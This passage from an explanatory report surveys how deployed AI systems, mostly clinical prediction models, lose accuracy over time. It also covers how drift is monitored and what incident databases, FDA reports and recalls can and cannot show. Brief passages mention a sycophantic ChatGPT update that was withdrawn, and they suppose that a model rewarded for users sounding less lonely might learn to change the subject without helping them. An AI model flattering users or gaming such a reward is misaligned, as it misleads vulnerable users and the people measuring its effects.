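Test results can mislead for the same reason. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) warns that predictive values from test sets with extra cases of disease may not apply in ordinary practice. In a test set where half the patients had sepsis, the model above would have a predictive value of 89%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that a real sepsis model had 62% sensitivity and 87.6% specificity across 31,951 hospital stays. Only 3.3% of the stays involved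 sepsis, so 14.5% of the model's warnings were correct.

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) has seen such a fall nationally. Every week it scores millions of primary-care patients on their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to veterans' records each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked the outcomes the following March. They counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk, as several VA operations do. The share of high-risk patients who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, adding an estimated 18,288 false positives.

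Most of that fall happened because the outcome became less common. The share of veterans who had it dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, and a rule that always flags the top tenth doesn't flag fewer people when fewer are at risk. In both the first year and the last, the score caught about 48% of the veterans who had the outcome. If its sensitivity had not changed, the predictive value would still have fallen to 14.4%.

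Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the timing only partly fits. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. The biggest drop, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019. The outcome period for the 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached American hospitals. Something else, such as a change in where veterans got care or how the VA recorded it, probably contributed.

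The drift also affected a measure of the quality of care. The VA tracks the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, and this stayed close to 3% from 2018 to 2020. But among those who had a visit, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within the 90 days rose from 61.2% to 69.1%. Some of those who did neither may still have benefited from the visit. A manager who saw only the steady 3% would not have known that the group of patients had changed.

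### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic

A sudden change in a model's inputs can overwhelm staff with alerts before anyone has checked its accuracy. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system. Between three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The number of patients fell 35% over the same period, from 10,159 to 6,634, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

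The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. This explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but none of the rise in the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have equalled only 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have been for newly admitted patients who were very ill, false alarms, or a mix of both.

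Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study cannot show whether the model got worse. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. This was reasonable on the evidence available, because even accurate alerts take up nurses' time, and many hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis rather than COVID-19.

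### Four hospital systems over two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of several systems. It followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Kopanitsa excluded any system whose model or alert threshold changed during the study, so drift had to come from changes in the patients, the data or the way staff worked.

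| System | Outcome predicted | Wait for the outcome | AUROC before launch, in months 0 to 5, and later | Calibration slope in the same periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1 to 3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 3 to 14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
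| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days, predicted from scans | 7 to 30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened within six months, while the early changes in AUROC were within the margin of error. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem later. Kopanitsa presents calibration worsening before AUROC as a general pattern, but the evidence from the other two systems is weaker. System C's early loss of calibration was small. System D mainly became worse at ranking patients, and its early loss of calibration could have been due to chance.

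Kopanitsa also looked for warning signs that a hospital can see without knowing any outcomes. Calibration worsened as more of the expected inputs were missing and as data arrived later. For system A, the association with calibration on a standardised scale was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for delays, compared with −0.05 for changes in patients' demographics. In systems A and B, the missing items were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished forms. Missing inputs could plausibly cause worse calibration, since a model that predicts deterioration will do worse without the latest blood pressure.

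The statistical evidence for that cause is limited, however. The study has at most 96 monthly observations, and two things that both get worse over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis allows for a time trend, which reduces this problem. A stronger test would be to repair the data feed and see whether calibration recovers. The systems are also anonymous and belong to a single organisation, so other researchers cannot easily check the results or assume that the same rates of decline apply elsewhere.

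### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for changes in the data and loss of performance, because these are different problems. The data test checks whether the distribution of patient data before deployment (p₀) is the same as the distribution afterwards (p₁). The performance test, described earlier, checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than the hospital decided to tolerate. A hospital can compare patient data right away, but it needs confirmed outcomes to measure performance.

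Each test can detect a change that the other would miss. A hospital may start seeing older patients without the model becoming less accurate. A new drug may make the model's predictions wrong while the inputs look the same as before. The hospital should therefore investigate when the data test raises an alarm, but not assume that the model needs repair.

With enough records, the data test will raise an alarm almost every time, even for small changes. The share of women among veterans in the VA study rose from 8.0% to 9.6% over the five yearly scores. With about 5.5 million records a year, even a rise from 8.0% to 8.1% would be about six standard errors if the two years were independent samples. A large hospital system therefore needs to set a minimum change for the data test too, such as a change large enough to have affected accuracy in the past.

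An earlier outcome can sometimes stand in for the final one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model of 30-day survival could also check how well it predicts survival to day five. This gives a warning 25 days sooner, but it will miss a problem that affects only later deaths.

Expert review is another way to avoid a long wait, as long as the reviewers also see patients the model did not flag, since all missed cases are among them. Suppose the sepsis model above assesses 10,000 patients and flags 1,700. Reviewers check 100 flagged patients and find that 47 had sepsis, which suggests about 800 correct warnings in all. They also check 300 of the 8,300 unflagged patients and find that seven had sepsis, which suggests about 190 missed cases. The estimated sensitivity is 800/990, or 81%. This estimate depends on only seven observed missed cases,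 so the true figure could be anywhere from about 67% to 91%.

Dolin and colleagues suggest that reviewers check the most informative cases, such as those where the model is least certain. This saves effort, but those cases contain more errors than average, so the analyst has to correct for how they were chosen. Experts can also disagree about the right answer. For pathology, Yousef and colleagues suggest using a consensus of several pathologists, further laboratory tests or the patient's later outcome as the standard.

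### Control charts that allow for different patients

The CUSUM chart described earlier, whose score rises with each error and never drops below its starting value, treats every case alike. Hospitals need to allow for differences in risk, because an 85-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to have an abnormal chest X-ray. In a risk-adjusted chart, the analyst first estimates the probability p of a positive result for each patient. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart multiplies the score by:

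2 / (1 + p) after a positive result

1 / (1 + p) after a negative result

If p is 10%, a positive result multiplies the score by 1.82 and a negative one by 0.91. If p is 50%, the multipliers are 1.33 and 0.67. A positive result therefore raises the score more when it was less expected.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used such charts in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* to track how often two commercial chest X-ray systems reported each finding. They adjusted for age and sex and used 5,000 simulated runs to set each alarm level, so that an unchanged system would set off a false alarm about 5% of the time. The charts recorded few shifts. Because they did not measure whether the findings were correct, an outbreak of pneumonia could have set off the same alarm as a fault in the AI.

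The study tested feasibility and is not evidence that the systems were safe. It used stored X-rays, and its authors include staff of Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the team extracted the data from one of the two NHS trusts too late, so the chart results cover only the other trust. A hospital planning a study that will last years needs to change such deletion settings before the study starts.

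Over three months, Luis and colleagues also recorded how often staff who read X-rays accepted the AI's findings. Acceptance stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, and they interpret the rise as a possible sign of growing over-reliance. It could also mean that the readers had learned when to rely on the AI. Without confirmed diagnoses, the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

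### When a correct warning looks wrong

Outcomes can mislead even when they arrive on time, because doctors act on the warnings. In the earlier example, the model flags 170 of 1,000 patients, including 80 of the 100 who would otherwise deteriorate. If doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of those 80 deteriorations, only 40 of the 170 warnings appear correct, and the predictive value appears to be 24% instead of 47%. Sensitivity appears to fall from 80% to 67%, because the model flagged 40 of the 60 patients who did deteriorate. Both figures would fall further if treatment prevented more of the deteriorations.

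Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, showed the size of this effect in simulations. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was about 40% off its true value in relative terms, and the predictive value about 65% off, although the model had not changed. They also derived a correction:

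true predictive value = observed predictive value + (share of all patients whose outcome the alerts prevented) / (share of all patients flagged)

In the example, the alerts prevented 40 deteriorations among 1,000 patients, or 4%, and the model flagged 17%. The correction gives 0.235 + 0.04/0.17 = 0.47, the right answer. No hospital can count deteriorations that did not happen, so Ansari and colleagues estimate the number from the treatment's effect and the number of extra patients who got it. This requires data on everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, and nobody can prove that the data are complete. Their method also assumes that the model makes one prediction per patient and influences doctors only through alerts.

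Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give clearer evidence, but it becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) suggest randomising whole units or hospitals instead, though they acknowledge that such trials can take years. An easier precaution is to run the model before launch without showing staff its alerts. This gives the hospital at least one measurement that the alerts could not have affected.

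Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the transplant patients go without it and die. A model retrained on those deaths then puts their chance of survival at zero, and the predictions would look excellent in the records.

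The size of this distortion in real studies is uncertain. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used sepsis alerts. If the alerts caused that difference, they also changed the outcomes that researchers would later use to evaluate a model that predicts sepsis deaths. The problem is smaller for a model that detects an existing disease, such as cancer confirmed by biopsy, because later treatment does not change whether the patient had the disease.

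Kopanitsa's results may contain some of this distortion. Systems A and B, which prompt staff to act quickly, lost the most calibration. Their intercepts show that they increasingly overstated risk, as would happen if staff were preventing the predicted outcomes. However, the share of system A's predictions followed by the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which gives little sign of widespread prevention unless patients were also becoming sicker. System A's predictions could also have seemed more accurate than they were, because the outcome was transfer to intensive care and a high score might persuade doctors to transfer a patient. The study mentions this kind of feedback but does not measure it.

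### Fairness drift over eleven years of surgery

A model that is fair at first may become unfair over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on VA operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They checked each model every quarter on operations from 2014 to 2023. The full 11 years of data covered 1.74 million operations. One copy of each model stayed unchanged, and software recalibrated the other whenever its calibration worsened. Surgeons did not use these models, so the predictions could not have altered the outcomes.

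The pneumonia model lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibration helped both groups but did not close the new gap. The readmission model also became less accurate, but its racial gap stayed stable. The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three models when they were left unchanged. Recalibration returned this gap almost to its original size in the readmission model, limited its growth in the mortality model and had no effect on it in the pneumonia model.

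The calibration gap between men and women narrowed in the unchanged pneumonia model because calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women. Recalibration helped men more, which left a larger gap than in the unchanged model. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have counted recalibration as a failure, so it also has to track calibration for each group.

Whether the models favoured women also depends on whether a false alarm or a missed complication does more harm. At the start, the models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women, mostly because they wrongly flagged fewer women who recovered well. But the readmission model's miss rate was about 14 points higher for women than for men, and the pneumonia model's was also higher for women, though the size of that gap is very uncertain.

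Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many combinations of group, outcome and measure without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a 1% significance threshold instead of the usual 5%. Women accounted for only 9% of operations, so an update designed to improve average performance will mostly reflect what works for men. The study is good evidence that fairness can drift in either direction, but weak evidence about how often it does so in models that hospitals use.

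### What the 91% figure means

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 cases, each pairing one of four standard types of model with one of 32 datasets. The 91% is the share of these pairs that degraded, not the share of AI systems that fail. For each pair, the researchers simulated 20,000 launches. In each launch, they trained a model on a year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date, and divided its later error by its error at the start.

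None of the 128 cases was an AI system in use, and none involved a language model or the diagnosis of a patient. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 airports, 11 share prices, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. The cases were far from independent, because the same weather can delay flights at several airports and share prices tend to move together. Some failures probably reflect a poor match between model and task. For example, a random forest, one of the four model types, cannot predict a share price higher than any in its training data, so it will fail if the price keeps rising.

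The 91% includes slow declines as well as sudden failures, so it doesn't measure how bad the typical decline was. The researchers also never updated a model after its simulated launch, because they wanted to see what happened without updates.

Models can lose accuracy at different rates on the same data. On one dataset that Vela and colleagues tested, a neural network became inaccurate after about a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. They had chosen datasets without abrupt changes, so a hospital cannot assume that a model is still accurate just because its data look stable.

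### When updating helps, and what it costs

The mildest update is recalibration, which adjusts the stated risks, usually without changing how patients are ranked. In the ward example, halving every stated risk would make the model accurate again. A hospital can also add new inputs or refit the whole model. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* explains that full refitting is not usually preferred, because a model trained only on a small amount of new data can learn patterns that occur there by chance. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. Recalibration would not help the VA's own score, which ranks veterans from 0 to 99, because the ranking would stay the same.

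There is fairly good evidence that updating can restore performance. In the surgery study, six recalibrations returned the readmission model's accuracy and calibration to their original levels or better. For deaths and pneumonia, updating kept calibration stable but did not restore accuracy. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) cites a study of acute kidney injury in which updating also improved performance. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reports that automatic updates quickly corrected drift in models for New York hospital patients with COVID-19, though the test used past records.

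Even a successful update can make some results worse. After recalibration, the readmission model identified a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start, probably because readmissions had become less common, so the update lowered the predicted risks and fewer patients crossed the fixed threshold of 8.8%. In the ward example, which is an extreme case, halving the predicted risks to 5% and 15% leaves nobody above the 20% threshold, so the specialist team has no patients to visit. A hospital that recalibrates a model therefore has to review the threshold at the same time.

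Vela and colleagues point out that regular retraining also needs a rule for when to start, a reliable method and a constant supply of recent outcomes. Automatic updates require software that staff must maintain and monitor. Dolin and colleagues add that a model which updates itself continually is hard to audit and may respond to random fluctuations, becoming less accurate without anyone noticing.

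Retraining can also make a fault permanent. If laboratory results have started to arrive late, a retrained model will learn to do without them, even though repairing the connection may be better. If doctors have been preventing the predicted outcomes, the model will learn to rate patients like those they saved as low risk and stop flagging them, so these patients may not get the treatment that protected the others. Before retraining, a hospital should check its data feeds and estimate how far treatment has changed the outcomes. It can then run the new version silently beside the old one and compare their errors for each group of patients before deciding which to use.

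## What incident reports can and cannot show

Hospitals can compare an AI system's predictions with what later happened to their patients, but few other organisations keep the records needed to do this. Much of what the public knows about AI failures therefore comes from incident reports, which describe single harms that somebody noticed and wrote down. Researchers often use three public collections: the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), and the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. These cover far more AI systems than any long-term study does, but the number of reports can rise sharply even as the systems become safer.

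### How a harm becomes a record

Before a harm enters one of these collections, somebody has to notice it, connect it with AI and report it. An editor, a regulator or software then has to classify it. Cases drop out or change at every step, and some kinds of harm are much more likely to drop out than others.

Failures to act are especially hard to notice. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated a major earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Someone who gets no warning has little reason to suspect that their phone should have given one. The AI Incident Database added the case more than three years later, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a regular summary of new entries. If the imaginary hospital chatbot told a patient with chest pain to wait, and the patient died at home, the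 death would look like any other death from a heart attack.

People may also know that something went wrong but not that AI was involved. One entry added in 2026 concerns a 2021 wrongful arrest in which Maryland police allegedly relied on a lead from facial recognition. People also sometimes attribute incidents to AI when it wasn't involved. Many titles in the database describe a video or image as "purportedly" AI-generated, presumably because nobody has confirmed how it was made.

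Whether people report a harm depends partly on whether it makes a good story. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two problems with ChatGPT in spring 2025. A sycophantic update produced funny and alarming screenshots, which spread on Twitter until OpenAI withdrew the update. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to develop over weeks of conversation, and OpenAI did not respond in a comparable way. The second problem was also harder to fix, as the researchers acknowledge, so publicity is only one possible explanation for the difference in OpenAI's response.

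A report's classification can also be misleading. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found two reports classed as deaths in the FDA's records on AI devices. Both came from relatives of people who had used a blood glucose meter. One report included a statement that the death was unrelated to the meter, and the other contained no indication that the meter had played a part.

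### Three collections with different rules

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors also search the news themselves. By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached Incident 1618. The editors added 148 incidents between May and July, compared with 109 in Atherton's previous roundup, but many of the 148 had happened years earlier. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had seen reports of fake election videos there and searched back through local news for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

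The database also mixes failures with deliberate misuse. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, an earlier classification of the database's records, classified 51% of the incidents as intentional, and the most common type of system was a deepfake video generator. A tool that produces a convincing fake for a fraudster has worked as its user wanted, so such cases reveal little about reliability.

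The OECD uses software instead of submissions to track AI incidents. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then sort the events. An event is an "incident" if AI contributed to actual harm and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Of 17 entries from the first two days of that month, nine were hazards, and seven of those described somebody giving a warning, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction.

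The monitor can also count an event twice. It adds articles to an existing entry for only four days, and the OECD says that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. An entry dated 2 December 2026 covers Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, which newspapers around the world had reported in September 2025.

The FDA's database, MAUDE, contains both mandatory and voluntary reports. The law requires manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Clinicians, patients and consumers can report voluntarily.

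| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | FDA's MAUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, plus editors who search the news | Journalists, whose articles the software collects | Manufacturers, importers and care facilities by law; others by choice |
| What counts | Harms and near harms from AI in use, including misuse | Actual harm, and events that could lead to harm | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions |
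| Size | Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 |
| What is missing | Most harms that reached neither the press nor an editor | Harms without news coverage | Harms nobody linked to a device, and how often people used each device |

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of hidden cases from the overlap between two lists. If two lists have 100 cases each and 20 cases appear on both, the total is about 100 × 100 / 20, or 500. The method requires independent lists, but the first two collections both depend on the news, so a harm the news ignores is likely to be missing from both. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that these voluntary collections are not built to work together, which makes matching their entries difficult.

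### Why the count goes up

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% rise, according to Stanford AI Index figures quoted by the security blog RockCyber. These totals are provisional, since Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the numbers for past years keep changing as editors add cases.

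In the OECD's monitor, by contrast, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share also falls when newspapers print more about investments and product launches, so the decline does not show that AI has become safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention while others lose it. A theme can shrink because journalists have lost interest in it. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and began relabelling older entries, so a trend across that date may partly reflect the new method.

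The number of reports about any system is the product of three quantities:

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

The following table uses invented numbers for the hospital chatbot. In each version of the second year, reports double from 20 to 40 for a different reason.

| Invented scenario | Conversations | Failures per million conversations | Failures | Share reported | Reports |
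|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 200 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year: more use | 4 million | 100 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Second year: more press attention | 1 million | 200 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Second year: more dangerous | 1 million | 400 | 400 | 10% | 40 |

Reports of dangerous answers from a hospital's chatbot could double because people use it more or because press attention makes them more likely to report failures. If the number of conversations has quadrupled, the failure rate per conversation has halved, but the hospital should still worry because 400 patients get dangerous answers instead of 200. If press attention explains the increase, the chatbot has not changed. To tell these cases apart, the hospital needs to know how many conversations took place, which it can find in its own logs, and what share of failures people report. It could estimate that share by having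 clinicians review a random sample of conversations and checking how many of the failures they find had already been reported.

Outsiders usually know neither how many incidents an AI system has been involved in nor how much it is used. Dividing the AI Incident Database's yearly total by the number of ChatGPT messages would be meaningless, because most of the incidents have nothing to do with ChatGPT. In medicine, the number of products is at least known. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the number of AI devices with FDA authorisation grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025. Incident reports would have risen over those years even if every device had been equally safe. But nobody publishes how many patients each device serves, so outsiders can't calculate incident rates as they can for Waymo, which publishes its mileage.

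### Reports on medical devices

Babic and colleagues linked 943 MAUDE reports to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a blood glucose meter and a machine that identifies microbes, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. (The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but in its breakdown the four largest product types account for only 82%.) The two products may be unusually faulty or unusually widely used, or their manufacturers may report more conscientiously. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right from the database because it contains no figures on use.

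The individual reports are also incomplete. All 943 lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Without a date, nobody can tell which version of the software was running.

Another team analysed 266 reports on machine-learning devices. According to Sebin and Sebin's summary, 16% described actual harm, 9% described effects on the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses. The 16% is a share of reports, so it does not measure how often these devices harm patients. It depends heavily on the rule that companies must report dangerous malfunctions even when nobody was hurt. If companies reported more of those malfunctions, the 16% would fall even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

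Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* reports that problems in how people used the devices were more likely to lead to harm than other problems, such as algorithm errors. This is a good reason to study the people as well as the software. However, incident reports probably understate the harm from algorithm errors, because a wrong answer from an algorithm can look normal, while a nurse can easily see that a colleague has used a device wrongly.

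Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's idea of a malfunction does not suit AI. Suppose a model's label states that it detects 80% of cancers. When it misses one, it may be working as described, so there may be nothing to report. A single missed cancer also can't show that the model misses twice as many cancers in Black patients as in White patients, or that its accuracy is gradually declining.

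### What recalls add

A recall is a stronger signal than a report, because a company has accepted that something needs fixing. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that companies start nearly all recalls themselves, and that the FDA's definition covers correcting a product as well as removing it. A recall can therefore be a software patch that does not require hospitals to send the device back.

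*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those missing this information.

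Other characteristics of the devices may explain much of this difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and many other factors. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a risk of recall within a year of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. Where the information was missing, the hazard of recall (the rate at which recalls occur over time) was 1.39 times as high as with a study. The interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the result is compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still present it as a finding because they accept an 80% probability that the hazard is higher, a looser standard than researchers usually apply.

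The adjustment may also hide part of a real effect, because it accounts for problems that people reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing lets faults through and those faults lead to recalls, adjusting for the faults also removes some of the effect of poor testing. The study therefore gives modest support to the idea that clinical testing prevents recalls, but it cannot show how large the effect is.

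Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching problem report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries searched. A hospital that waited for public reports would have had no warning about these devices. The researchers matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they probably missed some reports, but a lack of reports is still poor evidence that a device is safe.

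Other studies count recalls differently. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 113 recalls of 40 devices. A study described in Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance more likely to be recalled* found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. One device can be recalled several times, so a rise in recalls may come from only a few products.

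Recall records give causes only in broad terms. Chen, Teng and colleagues examined 162 recalls of AI devices and found that companies blamed software design for 42%, against 7% for comparable medical devices in general, partly because every AI device contains software and most other devices contain little or none. "Software design" could mean a faulty model or a screen that shows the wrong patient's name. For another 23%, the recorded cause was that the company was still investigating.

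Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied radiology devices in *The absence of full lifecycle risk management for AI-based medical devices in radiology*. According to Sebin and Sebin, 44.9% of the devices had received new software versions, and the team found links between adverse events, recalls and software defects. These links are a good reason to track updates, but they do not show that updates cause harm. A company may issue an update because a fault has already hurt someone, and the update may itself be the recall. To tell whether an update caused harm or responded to it, every report would need to include the software version, and Sebin and Sebin point out that records of updates and of safety events are often not connected.

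### Adding up reports from the public

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, which is designed to find patterns. People who use or are affected by one particular AI system report their bad experiences to an organisation, which could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The organisation decides in advance what pattern would make it act, and combines the reports as they arrive. The AI Incident Database collects separate events involving any AI system, so its entries cannot be combined this way to describe how one system behaves.

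Dai, Raji and colleagues take as their model VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. They argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner. They suggest that a charity could similarly collect complaints about a bank's loan algorithm and discover that it rejects financially healthy Black applicants more often than others.

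To see whether a group is over-represented, the organisation has to compare the group's share of the reports with its share of the users. The comparison depends on who reports as well as who is harmed:

reports per user in group A / reports per user in group B = (harm rate in A / harm rate in B) × (reporting rate in A / reporting rate in B)

Suppose the hospital chatbot has 2,000 users who write in Spanish and 8,000 who write in English, and the hospital receives 40 reports of harm from the first group and 60 from the second. That is 2 reports per 100 Spanish users and 0.75 per 100 English users, a ratio of about 2.7. If both groups are equally likely to report harm, Spanish users experience it 2.7 times as often. If Spanish users are half as likely as English users to report it, the true ratio is 5.3, and if they are twice as likely, it is 1.3. A hospital that is confident neither group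 is more than twice as likely as the other to report harm can therefore conclude that Spanish users experience it more often, but not how much more often.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers makes this kind of assumption by setting a limit on how much reporting can vary. It then tests for excess harm as reports come in, while controlling the risk of a false alarm. The results depend on that limit being right. If Spanish speakers were harmed twice as often as others but were a quarter as likely to report it, perhaps because the form was in English, they would file half as many reports per person and appear to be the safer group.

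Dai, Raji and colleagues discuss other weaknesses. Only people who think something went wrong will report, organised groups can flood a system with complaints, and many people will never learn that it exists. An outside organisation that collects the reports can run out of money, and a company that collects them itself can ignore them or keep them private. The researchers knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so the design is promising but there is little evidence that it works.

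### Using reports to decide what to measure

Reports are most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, which drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The comments pointed to kinds of error that could endanger patients. The researchers give the example of a scribe that makes mistakes about medicines that must be taken on a schedule. A few such comments are enough reason for a hospital to add scheduled medicines to its regular tests and have reviewers look for the error in a random sample of notes. Unlike the comments, the sample would show how common the error is.

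Sebin and Sebin report that reviewers examined 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics that used a language model to advise clinicians. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the consultations, or 7.8%. Sixty-seven of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Incident reports would have captured only the cases that somebody recognised as harmful and reported.

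Clinicians also make mistakes without the tool, so even a reliable rate of bad advice cannot show whether the tool made patients worse off unless there is a comparison group. A later randomised trial of the tool, with 9,691 patients, found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool.

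## Following the people who use AI systems

Some harms never produce an incident that anyone could report. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year may gradually stop phoning his friends, even if every answer he gets is accurate and kind. A doctor who lets software find suspicious growths may slowly get worse at finding them herself, without any patient knowing. To detect such harms, researchers have to track how users change over time as well as check the AI's answers. They also need to estimate what would have happened without the AI, because people become lonely and lose skills for many other reasons.

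Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that safety testing has mostly missed these harms because it covers one conversation at a time. In their example, a user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times in a single conversation may just be curious, but ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may point to a growing risk, although the amount of text is about the same.

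Randomised trials and field studies are two ways of gathering evidence over time. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different chatbots by chance, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbots. But trials lose participants, usually last only weeks, and may change how people behave, since participants know they are being recorded. Field studies examine what people do on their own, often on a huge scale, but they can't separate the effect of a chatbot from everything else in its users' lives, and companies hold most of the data.

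The third approach simulates users with language models. It puts nobody at risk, but the simulated users drift into unrealistic stories as the conversations accumulate, and they may behave like stereotypes. They also can't reveal kinds of harm missing from the model's training data, so simulation seems better suited to exploring a suspected harm than to discovering a new one.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to estimate users' psychological state from their messages and train models to improve that state. They concede that a person who never mentions a symptom may still have it. Training on such estimates is also risky because a model rewarded when users sound less lonely might learn to change the subject without making them less lonely.

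### Four weeks with ChatGPT

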